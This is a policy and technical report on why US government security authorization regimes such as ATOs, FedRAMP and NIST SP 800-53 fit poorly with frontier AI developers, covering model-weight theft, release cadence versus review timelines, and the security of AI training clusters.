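# Where government security regimes fit poorly with commercial machine learning infrastructure

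## How governments authorize systems and what AI developers need to protect

An authorization to operate (ATO) is a government official's formal decision to accept the remaining risk of a computer system and let it run. US federal agencies need one for each of their information systems, and commercial cloud companies that want federal customers go through a version of the same process. Reviewers compare the system with a written catalog of controls, which are individual security requirements such as multi-factor login or monitoring at a network boundary. The companies that train the most capable AI models developed largely outside this process. They run huge clusters of AI chips, change their software constantly, and hold model weights, which don't fit well into a scheme meant for agency records. Governments now buy services from these companies and also worry that foreign states will steal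 from them. An ATO is much more relevant to the purchases than to the risk of theft.

### One system through the process

Suppose a federal benefits agency wants a tool that summarizes claimants' letters for its caseworkers. The letters are stored in an agency database. Caseworkers open a web page, which sends the text to a commercial language model that a vendor runs in its own data centers. White House budget office policy requires federal agencies to follow the *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for them. Most of the paperwork passes among a system owner, who runs the project; a control assessor, who checks it; and an authorizing official, the senior manager who decides whether the agency can accept the risk.

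The agency first draws the authorization boundary, the line around the hardware, software and services that the authorization will cover. The web page and the database go inside. The vendor owns the model, and in such cases NIST recommends a formal agreement, such as a contract, that says where the boundary runs. In practice the agency would probably treat the model as a separate cloud service and rely on that service's own assessment. The system owner also lists the types of information the tool will handle, maps how they move, and does a first risk assessment.

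The owner and whoever is responsible for the letters then use those documents to categorize the system. They mark the harm that would follow if the letters leaked, if someone altered them, or if the tool went down as low, moderate or high in each case. For ordinary federal systems, the highest mark becomes the rating of the whole system (the "high-water mark"). Letters about disability and income might score moderate for leaks and low for downtime, which makes the tool a moderate system. For national security systems, the three marks stay separate. The authorizing official, or a designated deputy, approves the rating.

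The rating determines the control baseline, the default set of controls the agency starts from. The baselines are drawn from the catalog in NIST Special Publication 800-53. SaltyCloud's *NIST 800-53 Rev 4 vs Rev 5* counts 1,196 controls and control enhancements in 20 families, and myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5* lists 370 of them in the High baseline. A higher rating often adds detail to an existing requirement. For example, every system needs account management, but at moderate the agency must also disable unneeded accounts and deal with idle logins, and at high it must also monitor accounts for unusual use. NIST (2025) updated the catalog in August 2025 and left the baselines unchanged.

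The owner then tailors the baseline by dropping controls that have no purpose in this system, substituting others where a required one won't work, filling in blanks such as time limits, and adding any others that the risk assessment shows are needed. The owner also marks the controls that the tool inherits because the agency already provides them centrally, such as guards at the building. For some kinds of system, a ready-made set of tailoring changes exists, known as an overlay. This step produces a security plan, which describes how each control will work, and a strategy for monitoring the controls later. By signing the plan, the authorizing official determines most of the work that follows. NIST also lets an organization skip the baselines and assemble its own set of controls for a highly specialized system, and gives weapons systems and medical devices as examples.

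Implementation needs no new signature. Engineers build what the plan describes and find that some of it can't work as written. The owner then corrects the plan to match the system as it stands, and the assessor works from the corrected plan.

The authorizing official chooses the assessor, decides how independent that person must be, and approves the test plan. The assessor then reports whether each control is in place, works as intended and produces the desired result. Suppose the assessor finds two unpatched servers and a log that the tool deletes too early. The owner patches the servers at once and the assessor retests them, but the original finding stays in the report. Fixing the log problem will take longer, so it goes into a plan of action and milestones, which lists unfixed weaknesses with the tasks, resources and completion dates for each. The official can also accept a weakness as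 residual risk, in which case it needs no entry in the plan but stays in the assessment report.

The owner combines the security plan, the assessment report and the list of weaknesses into an authorization package, which the official uses to make the decision. NIST's glossary defines an ATO as a senior official's decision to authorize operation and to "explicitly accept the risk", and the official can't delegate that acceptance. A system can therefore receive an ATO with known weaknesses. The letter tool, for example, can go live before its logging problem is fixed, provided the official knows about it. The decision carries conditions and normally an expiry date. Older federal standards, which NIST's glossary still quotes, called this decision "accreditation", but below the word applies only to facilities that hold protected material.

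After launch, the owner tracks changes to the system, has controls retested on the agreed schedule, updates the list of weaknesses and reports to the official. When the authorization expires, or the reports show signs that the risk has changed, the owner submits an updated package for reauthorization. An agency with good enough monitoring can drop the expiry date and have the official review the risk at a set frequency instead, which NIST calls ongoing authorization. Going through the whole process for the first time commonly takes months.

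### The main US regimes

Most US regimes use all or part of this process. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) requires agencies to protect their own systems and is the legal basis for the process above. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses commercial cloud services, traditionally against baselines from the NIST catalog, so that many agencies can reuse one assessment, though each still issues its own ATO. Defense Department contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information must meet a shorter list of NIST requirements, SP 800-171, and the department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program checks whether they do. The department also grades commercial clouds by impact level, the highest of which allows information classified up to Secret. Classified work generally must take place in government-approved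 facilities, and the most sensitive intelligence requires an accredited, specially built room or building. NIST's standards don't bind national security systems unless the officials in charge of those systems adopt them.

### Model weights, training and serving

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well, and whoever has the file can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US policy research organization RAND, focuses on the weights because they are the product of the developer's spending on chips, data and algorithmic improvements. It cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both since superseded. A thief avoids the cost of training but still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per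 thousand tokens (word fragments) at 2024 prices. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

A developer can't undo the theft of its model weights the way it can cancel a stolen password. The thief has a complete working product, and the developer can't switch it off, patch it, see what people ask it or ban anyone from using it. Making further copies takes little more than disk space. RAND counted at least one such theft of a leading model by 2024, and perhaps two, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. The problem concerns only models that developers keep closed, since guarding any particular copy is pointless when the developer publishes the weights on purpose.

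AI developers need to protect the techniques and design know-how behind their models as well as the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months. This knowledge is spread across code, documents, chat messages and researchers' memories, and a short conversation can reveal some of it. Weights are easier to contain, because a developer can keep them on a small number of guarded systems. A weights file can also run to terabytes, which makes it slower to move and easier to notice leaving.

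Where the weights are kept depends on how the developer is using them. In training, a large cluster works on one model, often for weeks or months. The weights keep changing, and the cluster regularly saves checkpoints, copies from which the work can resume after a failure. Nearly finished versions therefore accumulate in storage before there is a product. Serving, also called inference, means running the finished model to answer users' requests. The weights stay fixed, but operators load them onto many machines, often in several data centers, and those machines take requests from the internet around the clock. The benefits agency's tool uses only serving. RAND also listed the research environment where staff adjust finished models, the developer's internal use, and installations that another organization runs on its own premises.

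Training is easier to isolate, at least in principle, because customers don't need access to the cluster. RAND noted that the commercial need for constant online access limits how far a developer can isolate the machines that serve models.

### Five security levels

The protection a system needs depends on who might attack it. RAND defined five classes of attack by the people, time, money and prior access behind them, and five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the protection a system needs against each class. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted both sets of definitions in 2026, so the scale is still in use.

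| Level | Attack the system should withstand | Scale of the operation | What the attacker starts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers who attack at random | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
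| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has much less | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's legitimate access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications |
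| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The definitions are worded more cautiously at higher levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority state operations. SL4 attacks are also more common than the table might suggest, since RAND estimated that the top states can run more than 100 of them a year.

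In 2024 RAND judged that no one could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since proposed a purpose-built SL5 facility for serving models, with one-way data links. Its designers accept limited connectivity and fixed software as tradeoffs.

The security levels rest on expert judgment. RAND interviewed about thirty security and AI specialists, who largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed sharply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The levels are therefore more reliable as descriptions of attackers than as lists of required defenses. The attacker budgets also date from 2024 and are based largely on the cost of human labor, so a small team with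 capable AI hacking agents may now be able to mount attacks expected only from a better-funded group.

### Safe to use, and safe from theft

The benefits agency's ATO determines whether the agency may use a commercial AI service with its claimants' letters. The approval is weak evidence that the vendor could stop a foreign state from stealing its model weights.

The agency based its rating on its own information, so if a state copies the vendor's weights and leaves the letters alone, the agency has lost nothing that it rated. Even if the vendor's service has its own FedRAMP authorization, that covers only the service sold to agencies, at a rating based on the government data in it. A thief could take the weights from the training cluster, a store of checkpoints or the research environment, all of which may lie outside the authorization boundary. The authorizing official accepted the risk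 of running a letter-summarizing tool, but nobody in the process accepted the risk that the vendor loses its model.

NIST's method seems more general than this example. Its risk assessments consider adversaries' capabilities and intentions, and its categorization counts harm to other organizations and to the nation. A developer could treat its model weights as the information at stake, rate them high and complete every step, and many of the resulting controls would probably make theft harder. But a high rating reflects how bad a loss would be and doesn't specify an attacker, and no step requires anyone to show that a 100-person state operation would fail to steal the weights.

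RAND's security scale gives some idea of the gap, because it treats each government standard as one measure among others within a level. SP 800-171 appears in SL3, and protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented information appears in SL5. Compliance with FedRAMP High is one of roughly forty measures that SL4 adds to the levels below it, along with hardware limits on how fast data can leave the weight store and four independent layers of security. By this scale, a developer with a FedRAMP High authorization has met one SL4 requirement and still has most of the work to do.

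In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) addressed the two aims with separate schemes. The first would extend FedRAMP to authorize AI developers for federal use, with requirements that scale with the sensitivity of the data and the impact of its loss. The second, a new law, would require developers of high-risk models to meet standards that include protection against nation-states, and government teams would check compliance by trying to break in. Mitch and colleagues expected the federal-use scheme to reach only developers that want government business, and doubted that it could demand much of them, because strict terms might deter them.

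## Authorization timelines and the pace of change in machine learning

Suppose the company behind the benefits agency's letter tool has never sold to the government before. FedRAMP (2025) estimates that at the start of fiscal 2025, in October 2024, such a company could expect to spend two to three years getting its cloud service authorized, and only if it found an agency willing to sponsor it. Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, now releases a new version of its Opus model about every two months. Comparing these figures somewhat exaggerates the problem, because FedRAMP authorizes a service rather than each model inside it, and because the program has since cut part of the wait.

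### Where the time goes

*Cloud Security* (2024), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives the fullest account of the authorization process. GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, questioned six agencies and 13 cloud companies that had been through the process.

The first delay comes before any review starts, when a company has to find a sponsor, meaning an agency willing to be the first to authorize the service. Four companies told GAO they had trouble finding one because agencies that wanted the product didn't want the work and cost of sponsoring it. Five of the six agencies said they were short of the money, staff or time to sponsor. Companies could also seek authorization from a joint board of officials from three departments, but by the start of fiscal 2025 the board had been inactive for nearly a year.

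Once it has a sponsor, the company writes the authorization package on FedRAMP's templates, which for one company meant producing entirely new security documents. Often the product has to change too. Eight companies described slow and costly work to adapt services built for commercial customers, and two of them had to change how their services encrypt data. An outside assessor then tests the controls, and companies complained that assessors interpret the same requirements differently. The sponsoring agency reviews the package, waits for fixes and issues its ATO, and then FedRAMP's own office checks the assessment again. One company blamed delays on turnover among authorizing officials, because each new official had to learn the system from scratch. Another waited several months for the joint board to answer a request for an update. Agencies also had complaints, and the Department of Veterans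 Affairs said that companies were slow to hand over security documents.

GAO didn't time the steps, and it warned that its small sample doesn't represent agencies and companies in general. FedRAMP has reported that the last stage, final authorization, was taking more than a year and sometimes close to two. Nearly 90 services were waiting, and the program planned to complete 50 authorizations in fiscal 2025. At that rate, the last service in line would have waited nearly two years. The program had authorized just over 350 services in its first 13 years.

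FedRAMP then moved nearly all its staff onto the backlog. In the final review, reviewers now checked whether agencies had the information they needed to decide for themselves, rather than trying to eliminate all risk. By the end of the fiscal year, the program had completed 131 authorizations under the traditional process and brought final review below 30 days. Much of the old wait was therefore time in a queue, which more staff and a narrower review could clear within a year. These changes didn't help companies that were still looking for a sponsor or rebuilding their encryption, and the redesigned process, FedRAMP 20x, is partly an attempt to shorten those earlier stages. FedRAMP had some reason to exaggerate the old program's problems because it had just overhauled it, but the companies had told GAO much the same thing two years earlier.

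### After the first approval

Authorized systems traditionally faced two further sources of delay, one of which was scheduled reauthorization. Older White House budget office policy called for a new authorization at least every three years, and sooner if the system changed significantly. Three years is a reasonable interval for a payroll system that changes little in that time. FedRAMP's *RFC-0007 Significant Change Notification Standard*, a 2025 draft, quotes the current policy on ongoing authorization, the alternative to a fixed term. Under that policy, reauthorization typically follows an event that raises risk above the level the agency had agreed to tolerate.

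According to Mondaq's *FedRAMP 20x Update on Significant Change Process and Assessment Scope Standards* (2025), a cloud provider also had to give the authorizing official 30 days' notice and request approval before making a significant change. Significant changes included adding new technology or an outside service, and adding or removing a security control. If a provider skipped the request, an agency could suspend or revoke its authorization.

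Approval could take far longer than 30 days. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, complained in December 2023 that a significant change request often took 4 to 12 months, on top of 12 to 18 months to review a new product. FedRAMP reprinted the complaint without disputing it. The alliance was lobbying for a faster process and did not explain how it got its numbers, so they are best read as a range that its members recognized. But FedRAMP itself blamed a few overburdened agency security teams for holding up features across the whole government, and in RFC-0007 it called the process a "devastating bottleneck".

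Many providers responded by running a separate version of their product for government customers, so that the commercial version could keep changing. Nearly every service authorized in fiscal 2023 and 2024 was one of these separate versions, which FedRAMP judged less effective, lower-quality and more expensive than the commercial ones.

### How many models appear during a review

If a review takes A months and a developer releases a new model every R months, about A/R models appear during the review. Anthropic's *Release notes* give a real value for R. The company launched Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24, 2025, followed by Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, Opus 4.7 on April 16, Opus 4.8 on May 28, Opus 5 on July 24 and Opus 5.5 on September 22. The five successors came out over 302 days, 42 to 73 days apart, or about one every 60 days.

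If authorization takes 30 months (A), the middle of the old two-to-three-year estimate, and a new model comes out every two months (R), then A/R is 15, and the model described in the company's first draft of the package would be 15 versions old by the end. During a 60-day review, one new model would come out. The ratio also depends on what counts as a release. Anthropic's notes list nine model launches of all kinds over the same 302 days, or one about every 34 days, which would raise the ratio for a 30-month review to about 27.

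A model may be retired before its authorization review ends. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 retired on November 30, 2026, 14 months after its launch, and requests to a retired model fail. A 30-month review that began on launch day would have ended 16 months after the model retired. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice of a retirement, which is less time than many agencies used to need to approve a replacement. These dates apply to the platforms that Anthropic operates. Amazon and Google set their own schedules for Claude models on Bedrock and Google's own offering, so an agency that buys through them may be able to keep a model for longer.

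For a service that is already authorized, A is the time to approve one change, so 15 doesn't apply. Using the trade group's figure of 4 to 12 months, government users would have run two to six versions behind commercial users if officials had treated each new model as a significant change. That gap is still large, but unlike a 30-month lockout, it can be fixed with a change to the approval rules that leaves the initial review as it is.

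Hardware changes more slowly. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, said in 2024 that it would release a new generation every year instead of every two years, so a 30-month review would span two or three generations. Operators don't replace working chips that often, but they fill new data halls with the latest ones, so a growing service soon runs on equipment its assessor never saw. The software in between changes fastest. Several times a year, Nvidia publishes security fixes for its drivers, the programs an operating system uses to control the chips. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, usually has a new release every few weeks.

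### The Pentagon's 30-day target

On January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, directed its chief digital and AI office to arrange with AI vendors for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release. The department also made this a primary criterion for future model purchases. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's briefing for contractors, treats the 30-day figure as an express directive. If a new model came out every 60 days, a 30-day delay would make A/R one half, and military users would have the newest version for about half the time before its successor was released.

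The secretary listed ATOs among the "blockers" the department must eliminate, and wanted its components to accept one another's ATOs quickly. A new board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. The stated reason was that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a model's behavior matches what people intend.

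In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) called for the national security agencies to get the most advanced models "without delay." It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their procurement for rapid onboarding, though it set no deadline for any single model. It also told agencies to make sure that no company can materially modify an AI system that personnel depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A vendor that replaces its model every two months would seem to need that approval each time. The government can meet both demands only if it can make a considered decision on each new model within a few weeks.

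OpenAI's experience suggests that this is still hard for a first approval. In mid-June, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) reported that the company expected to join the Pentagon's AI portal within weeks. ChatGPT arrived on August 31, together with xAI's Grok (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) described "months of security testing" for a product cleared only for unclassified work. Adding a new vendor is a bigger job than updating a model already on the portal, so this case doesn't settle whether the 30-day target is achievable for updates.

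### The security cost of waiting

So far, authorization delays have left officials using older models. The delays may also weaken security, because an approved configuration ages while researchers and attackers keep finding flaws in it.

Google's threat intelligence group estimated that the mean time to exploit a vulnerability was minus seven days in 2025, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual report of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The time is counted from the release of a patch, so attacks began, on average, before a fix was available. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the same report's earlier values as 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024.

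Even the fastest approval process can't install a patch that nobody has written, so the figure doesn't quite show that every week of review is a week of exposure. The figure is also a mean, and a few flaws that attackers used long before a patch came out can pull it below zero even if attackers exploited many others only after a patch was released.

Patching quickly still matters, because more attackers exploit a flaw once it is public. In 2025 at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server software before there was a patch, and Help Net Security reports that three more exploited it after the patch shipped. That year several suspected Chinese espionage groups also exploited a flaw in SAP's business software after SAP had fixed it. An organization that waited months for permission to patch would have been exposed to all of these later attackers.

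It is less clear how often authorization rules caused that kind of wait. Significant changes needed prior approval, but an ordinary patch usually didn't count as one. Fixes were most likely to be delayed when they came with a redesign, such as moving to a new encryption module or replacing an outdated security tool. FedRAMP argued in RFC-0007 that the old process made cloud services less secure by obstructing such improvements. The argument is plausible, and probably stronger for AI services, because young serving software often delivers security fixes and new features in the same release. But neither FedRAMP nor GAO counted the intrusions that a delayed change would have prevented, so the size of the effect is unknown.

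### Which changes deserve a new review

Slower adoption has some advantages. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate, and a more gradual rollout would have limited the damage. AI services can also be interrupted soon after launch. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, suspended access to it three days later and restored it on July 1. An agency that waited 30 days to adopt the model would have avoided the interruption.

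Neither case is much of an argument for the old approval process, though. CrowdStrike's update was routine, and no authorizing official would have seen it in advance. Testing and staged release catch such errors, and the provider has to do both with or without official approval. Prior approval is more useful when a change makes the original assessment wrong, and FedRAMP has moved toward that test. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (February 2026) let existing providers notify agencies of most changes instead of asking permission, while still requiring strict change management. The current rules, in *Significant Change Notification* (2026), become mandatory for those providers in 2027. They sort changes roughly as follows, with drivers placed by analogy to FedRAMP's examples of other software.

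| Change to an AI service | FedRAMP's category | What the provider owes its agency customers |
|---|---|---|
| Routine security patch to a driver or software library | Routine recurring | No notice |
| New driver or operating system version that breaks existing software | Adaptive | Notice within 10 business days after finishing |
| New model in an approved AI service, with federal data going nowhere new | Adaptive | Notice within 10 business days after finishing |
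| Training on federal data, or sending it to a new outside service | Transformative | Notice 30 business days before starting, final plans 10 business days before, and reports afterward |
| Replacement of the management plane, the controllers and networks used to run the machines | Transformative | Notice 30 business days before starting, final plans 10 business days before, and reports afterward |
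| Move of the whole service to a different sensitivity class | Class change | A new assessment |

The provider decides which category applies, which is a weakness because a company in a hurry has an incentive to call a change small. FedRAMP can ask for the provider's records of each decision, and it can again require a provider under a corrective action plan to get approval before making changes. The RFC-0007 draft of April 2025 would have required an outside assessor to agree before a provider made a transformative change. Under the current rules, the provider "should" bring one in but doesn't have to, and only for decisions that need human judgment.

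The sorting seems about right for drivers and architecture. A bad driver can do a lot of harm because it has deep access to the machine, but that risk calls for testing a patch on a few machines and then installing it everywhere quickly. Whoever controls a new management plane, however, can reconfigure every machine in the cluster. Much of the old security plan would also describe equipment that no longer exists, and 30 business days is not long for an agency to work out what has changed.

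New weights are the hardest change to classify. Replacing one model with another doesn't change the login system, the encryption or the logs, so the official would learn almost nothing from reviewing several hundred controls again. But the model's behavior may change. The benefits agency's tool could start to misread disability claims, or a more capable model could do more damage with the same access to files. Testing the model on the agency's own letters would be a better check than a new authorization, and the agency could keep a standard set of letters ready and run the test in days. To test the model before using it, the agency needs either advance notice or control over when it switches.

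FedRAMP's category for a new model, like the original rating, depends on the government's data, not the model's value. A developer could load a far more capable model onto the same authorized machines and owe its government customers only a notice within ten business days, even though the new model would give a foreign state much more reason to break in.

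## Control catalogs and the design of AI training clusters

A faster review doesn't help when a system has nothing that a requirement could apply to. The SP 800-53 catalog is meant to cover every kind of federal computer system, but several of its controls are much easier to carry out on a benefits agency's network than in a cluster that trains a frontier model.

The letter tool runs on a fairly ordinary network. Caseworkers' requests and an outside attacker's probes arrive over a few connections at the edge, where the agency can place firewalls that filter the traffic and inspect it for signs of attack. Engineers call traffic that crosses this edge "north-south" and traffic between machines inside it "east-west". The servers run a general-purpose operating system, so the agency can also install software that monitors which programs start, which files they open and where they connect. This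 software may detect an intruder who gets past the firewall, because the intruder still has to go through the operating system.

A training cluster has a network edge, and its servers usually run Linux, but most of its traffic stays inside that edge and largely bypasses the operating system. Training splits the work on one model among thousands of accelerators, the specialized chips that do the arithmetic. In each round, every accelerator processes its share of the data, then exchanges the resulting corrections to the model, called gradients, with the others. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) reports that a round takes about 20 seconds on Meta's clusters. In most large systems, no accelerator can start the next round until all of them have finished the exchange, so one slow machine delays the rest.

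Accelerators in a training cluster exchange data over the accelerator fabric, a very fast internal network, using remote direct memory access (RDMA). According to *The Life of a Token* (2026), network cards move data directly between the memories of two machines with little involvement from either main processor, and some can read and write an accelerator's memory. The operating system helps set up the connection but doesn't handle the data. Monitoring software on the server can detect that a training job is running but can inspect little of the data it sends.

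The division between the fabric and other networks is visible in the hardware. *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes a working cluster in which each eight-accelerator server has ten 400-gigabit-per-second ports, eight for the fabric and two for storage, plus one slow port for management. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a newer cluster that gives each accelerator 800 gigabits per second on the fabric and 200 on a conventional network for everything else.

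### Two comparisons of standards with clusters

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (February 2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, reviews the most widely used security standards, including SP 800-53, SP 800-171, the international standard ISO 27001 and SOC 2, which auditors use to assess service companies. It looks for assumptions about architecture, enforcement and visibility that do not hold in a data center with one owner and one tenant, built to train frontier models. Its main finding is that the common standards "were not designed to secure the AI training context". Most of the gaps it identifies concern the fabric, the management plane, firmware, checkpoints and attack detection. It also finds that, except for classified sites, data center standards rarely recommend enough protection against spies who pick up electromagnetic signals from equipment.

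*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a July draft numbered SP 800-239, compares AI data centers with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST had already written a threat analysis and an overlay. It divides both kinds of facility into zones for computing, storage, outside access and management, then lists the differences and the threats that follow from them. The draft covers serving as well as training but leaves the building, power and cooling to a separate effort. NIST took comments until September 25 and had published no revision by early December.

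Both groups compared requirements with designs. This is a good way to find controls that a design has no place to implement, but it can't show how often attackers exploit those gaps.

### Inspecting 40 petabits a second

FAI reports that inspection and enforcement points "simply don't exist" in accelerator fabrics. Some arithmetic shows why operators don't just add them. If 100,000 accelerators each have a 400-gigabit connection, the fabric can carry up to

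100,000 × 400 gigabits a second = 40 million gigabits a second, or 40 petabits a second.

Neither number is unusually high. According to Nvidia, the AI developer xAI was already expanding its Colossus cluster to 200,000 accelerators in 2024, and newer network fabrics run at twice the speed assumed here.

Palo Alto Networks' *PA-7500 Redefines Network Defense* (2025) lists a threat-inspection capacity of 1,400 gigabits a second for a very large commercial firewall with every slot filled. Covering the whole fabric would take about 28,600 of these firewalls, or one for every three or four accelerators. A single SAKURAONE server can send 3,200 gigabits a second, which is more than two of the firewalls could inspect together. The firewall in Cisco's *AI is here. Is your Firewall ready for Terabit-Scale Traffic?* is more compact and handles up to 600 gigabits a second. Operators can combine units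 to reach 8 terabits a second, but the fabric would need 5,000 of those combined systems.

The 40 petabits a second is a ceiling, because accelerators spend part of each round computing rather than sending data. But they tend to send at the same moment, so an inspection system sized for average traffic would delay the whole job at each peak. An operator could also inspect only the traffic between sections of the cluster. Salpekar and colleagues describe a Meta network in which the capacity within sections is 2.8 times the capacity between them. Applying that ratio to this example leaves about 14 petabits a second, which would still need about 10,000 of the Palo Alto firewalls.

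More firewalls wouldn't solve the problem. Each one adds delay, which engineers tune the system to avoid. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) reports that even software methods of managing fabric traffic responded too slowly for synchronized training. Firewalls also work by recognizing applications and attack patterns, but the fabric carries long runs of numbers addressed to memory locations. A thief's copy of the weights contains the same numbers as a legitimate one, so inspecting the contents would probably reveal very little.

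One partial solution is to enforce rules at each server's network connection. Akamai, which sells security software, promotes doing this on data processing units, which handle networking and security work without using the server's main processor. The claim that these units can enforce policy at full network speed comes from a vendor, but it is plausible for simple rules, such as which machines may connect to one another, because checking a connection against a list is much easier than examining everything sent over it.

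### The management plane and firmware

The slow port on the back of the server connects it to the cluster's management plane, which makes the port more useful to an attacker than its speed suggests. Each server typically has a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that works even when the main operating system is off. An administrator can use it to cut the power, change how the server starts and install new firmware, the built-in software that runs a hardware component. Guo and Tomlinson list known weaknesses in BMCs, including leaked credentials, insecure interfaces that give full remote access, and routes from the controller into the server itself.

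Ordinary data centers also have baseboard management controllers (BMCs), but in a training cluster one team may manage 12,500 nearly identical servers with one set of tools. An attacker who steals an administrator's login and finds a flaw in one BMC can probably exploit the same flaw in the others. The attacker could also take over the scheduler, the program that assigns work to servers, and submit a job that reads the weights, without needing a firmware flaw. FAI recommends giving the management plane the same protection as a network's most privileged systems.

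SP 800-53's controls on privileged accounts, remote access and configuration changes carry over well to training clusters. But an assessor who follows the sensitive data may treat the management network as low-risk because no weights travel over it, even though anyone who controls that network can reach every machine that holds them.

Firmware is harder to secure. It runs in network cards, accelerators, storage controllers and baseboard management controllers (BMCs), and it starts the server before the operating system loads. Guo and Tomlinson warn that malicious firmware can survive a reinstalled operating system and even a replaced disk. Monitoring software loads later and depends on what the hardware reports, so it can't reliably detect firmware that hides itself. A hardware root of trust, a protected component that checks software before it runs, is a better defense against tampering,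 but it offers less protection against a flaw or backdoor in firmware the manufacturer approved. FAI notes that buyers have little leverage over these manufacturers because so few companies make the key AI hardware.

### Checkpoints as backups and as models

Long training runs depend on checkpoints. In a worked design for 512 accelerators, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends saving one every five to ten minutes, first to fast drives inside the servers and then to shared storage. Each checkpoint contains the model's weights and the optimizer state, a set of running values needed to resume training but not to run a stolen copy of the model.

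The size of a model's weights file slows a thief much more at a rate-limited gateway than inside the cluster. Salpekar and colleagues mention a model with two trillion parameters, or weights, which take up 4 terabytes at two bytes each. One 400-gigabit fabric port could move that much data in 80 seconds, while a gateway out of the cluster limited to 100 megabits a second would need 3.7 days. Guo and Tomlinson suggest rate-limited gateways for high-security sites, where they would delay theft in a way that inspection inside the fabric can't.

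Sudden bulk copying is normal inside a training cluster. In the recovery system that Salpekar and colleagues built at Meta, accelerators that rejoin a job fetch the latest checkpoint directly from healthy ones, and thousands may do so within tens of seconds. An alarm triggered by large transfers of weights would go off at every recovery. An alarm based on the destination would be more useful, since replacement servers routinely need checkpoints and an engineer's laptop almost never does.

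FAI concluded that existing standards don't sufficiently cover the integrity of checkpoint systems or access to them. This slightly understates the coverage in SP 800-53, which already calls for protecting the confidentiality and integrity of backups. However, its backup controls mainly address data loss. At the moderate and high baselines, they call for an alternate storage site. This makes sense for an agency's claimant records, because losing the only copy would be a disaster, but storing model weights at a second site gives thieves another place to steal them. A developer can tailor the requirement, for example by encrypting the copies and keeping fewer of them, but someone must first recognize that a backup of the weights is as valuable as the finished model.

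### Constant failures and expensive containment

Parts of a large cluster are nearly always broken. If each of N parts fails independently once every T years on average, the first failure should come after about T/N years. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that with 100,000 network links, each lasting five years on average, the first would fail after about 26 minutes.

Other parts fail too. Salpekar and colleagues report one failure every 18 minutes in Meta's training on 100,000 accelerators. For a smaller job, they report 2.3 interruptions a day per thousand servers, which would be about one every 50 minutes on 100,000 accelerators if each server holds eight. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) collects older results, including 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Meta's Llama 3 on 16,384 accelerators. It also reports 38,236 explicit failures in three months on 9,600 accelerators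 at ByteDance, but that figure counts detected faults and can't be compared directly with interruptions. Guo and Tomlinson write that failures happen "daily, sometimes hourly", which seems about right for mid-sized clusters but too low for the largest.

A list of components in a security plan would soon be out of date. A reboot fixes some failures without changing the equipment, but hardware caused 78% of the interruptions on Meta's smaller job, and automated tools removed many of the faulty servers. The high baseline in SP 800-53 already calls for automated tools to keep the inventory current, so the control itself can accommodate frequent changes. An assessor would have to test the live database and the process that admits new servers, including whether anyone checks their firmware before they join the job.

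Discarded drives may still hold part of a model. Salpekar and colleagues describe a firmware bug that locked storage drives into read-only mode. If a drive holding checkpoints failed this way, technicians couldn't erase it by writing over it. They would have to destroy the drive or rely on encryption that was already in place.

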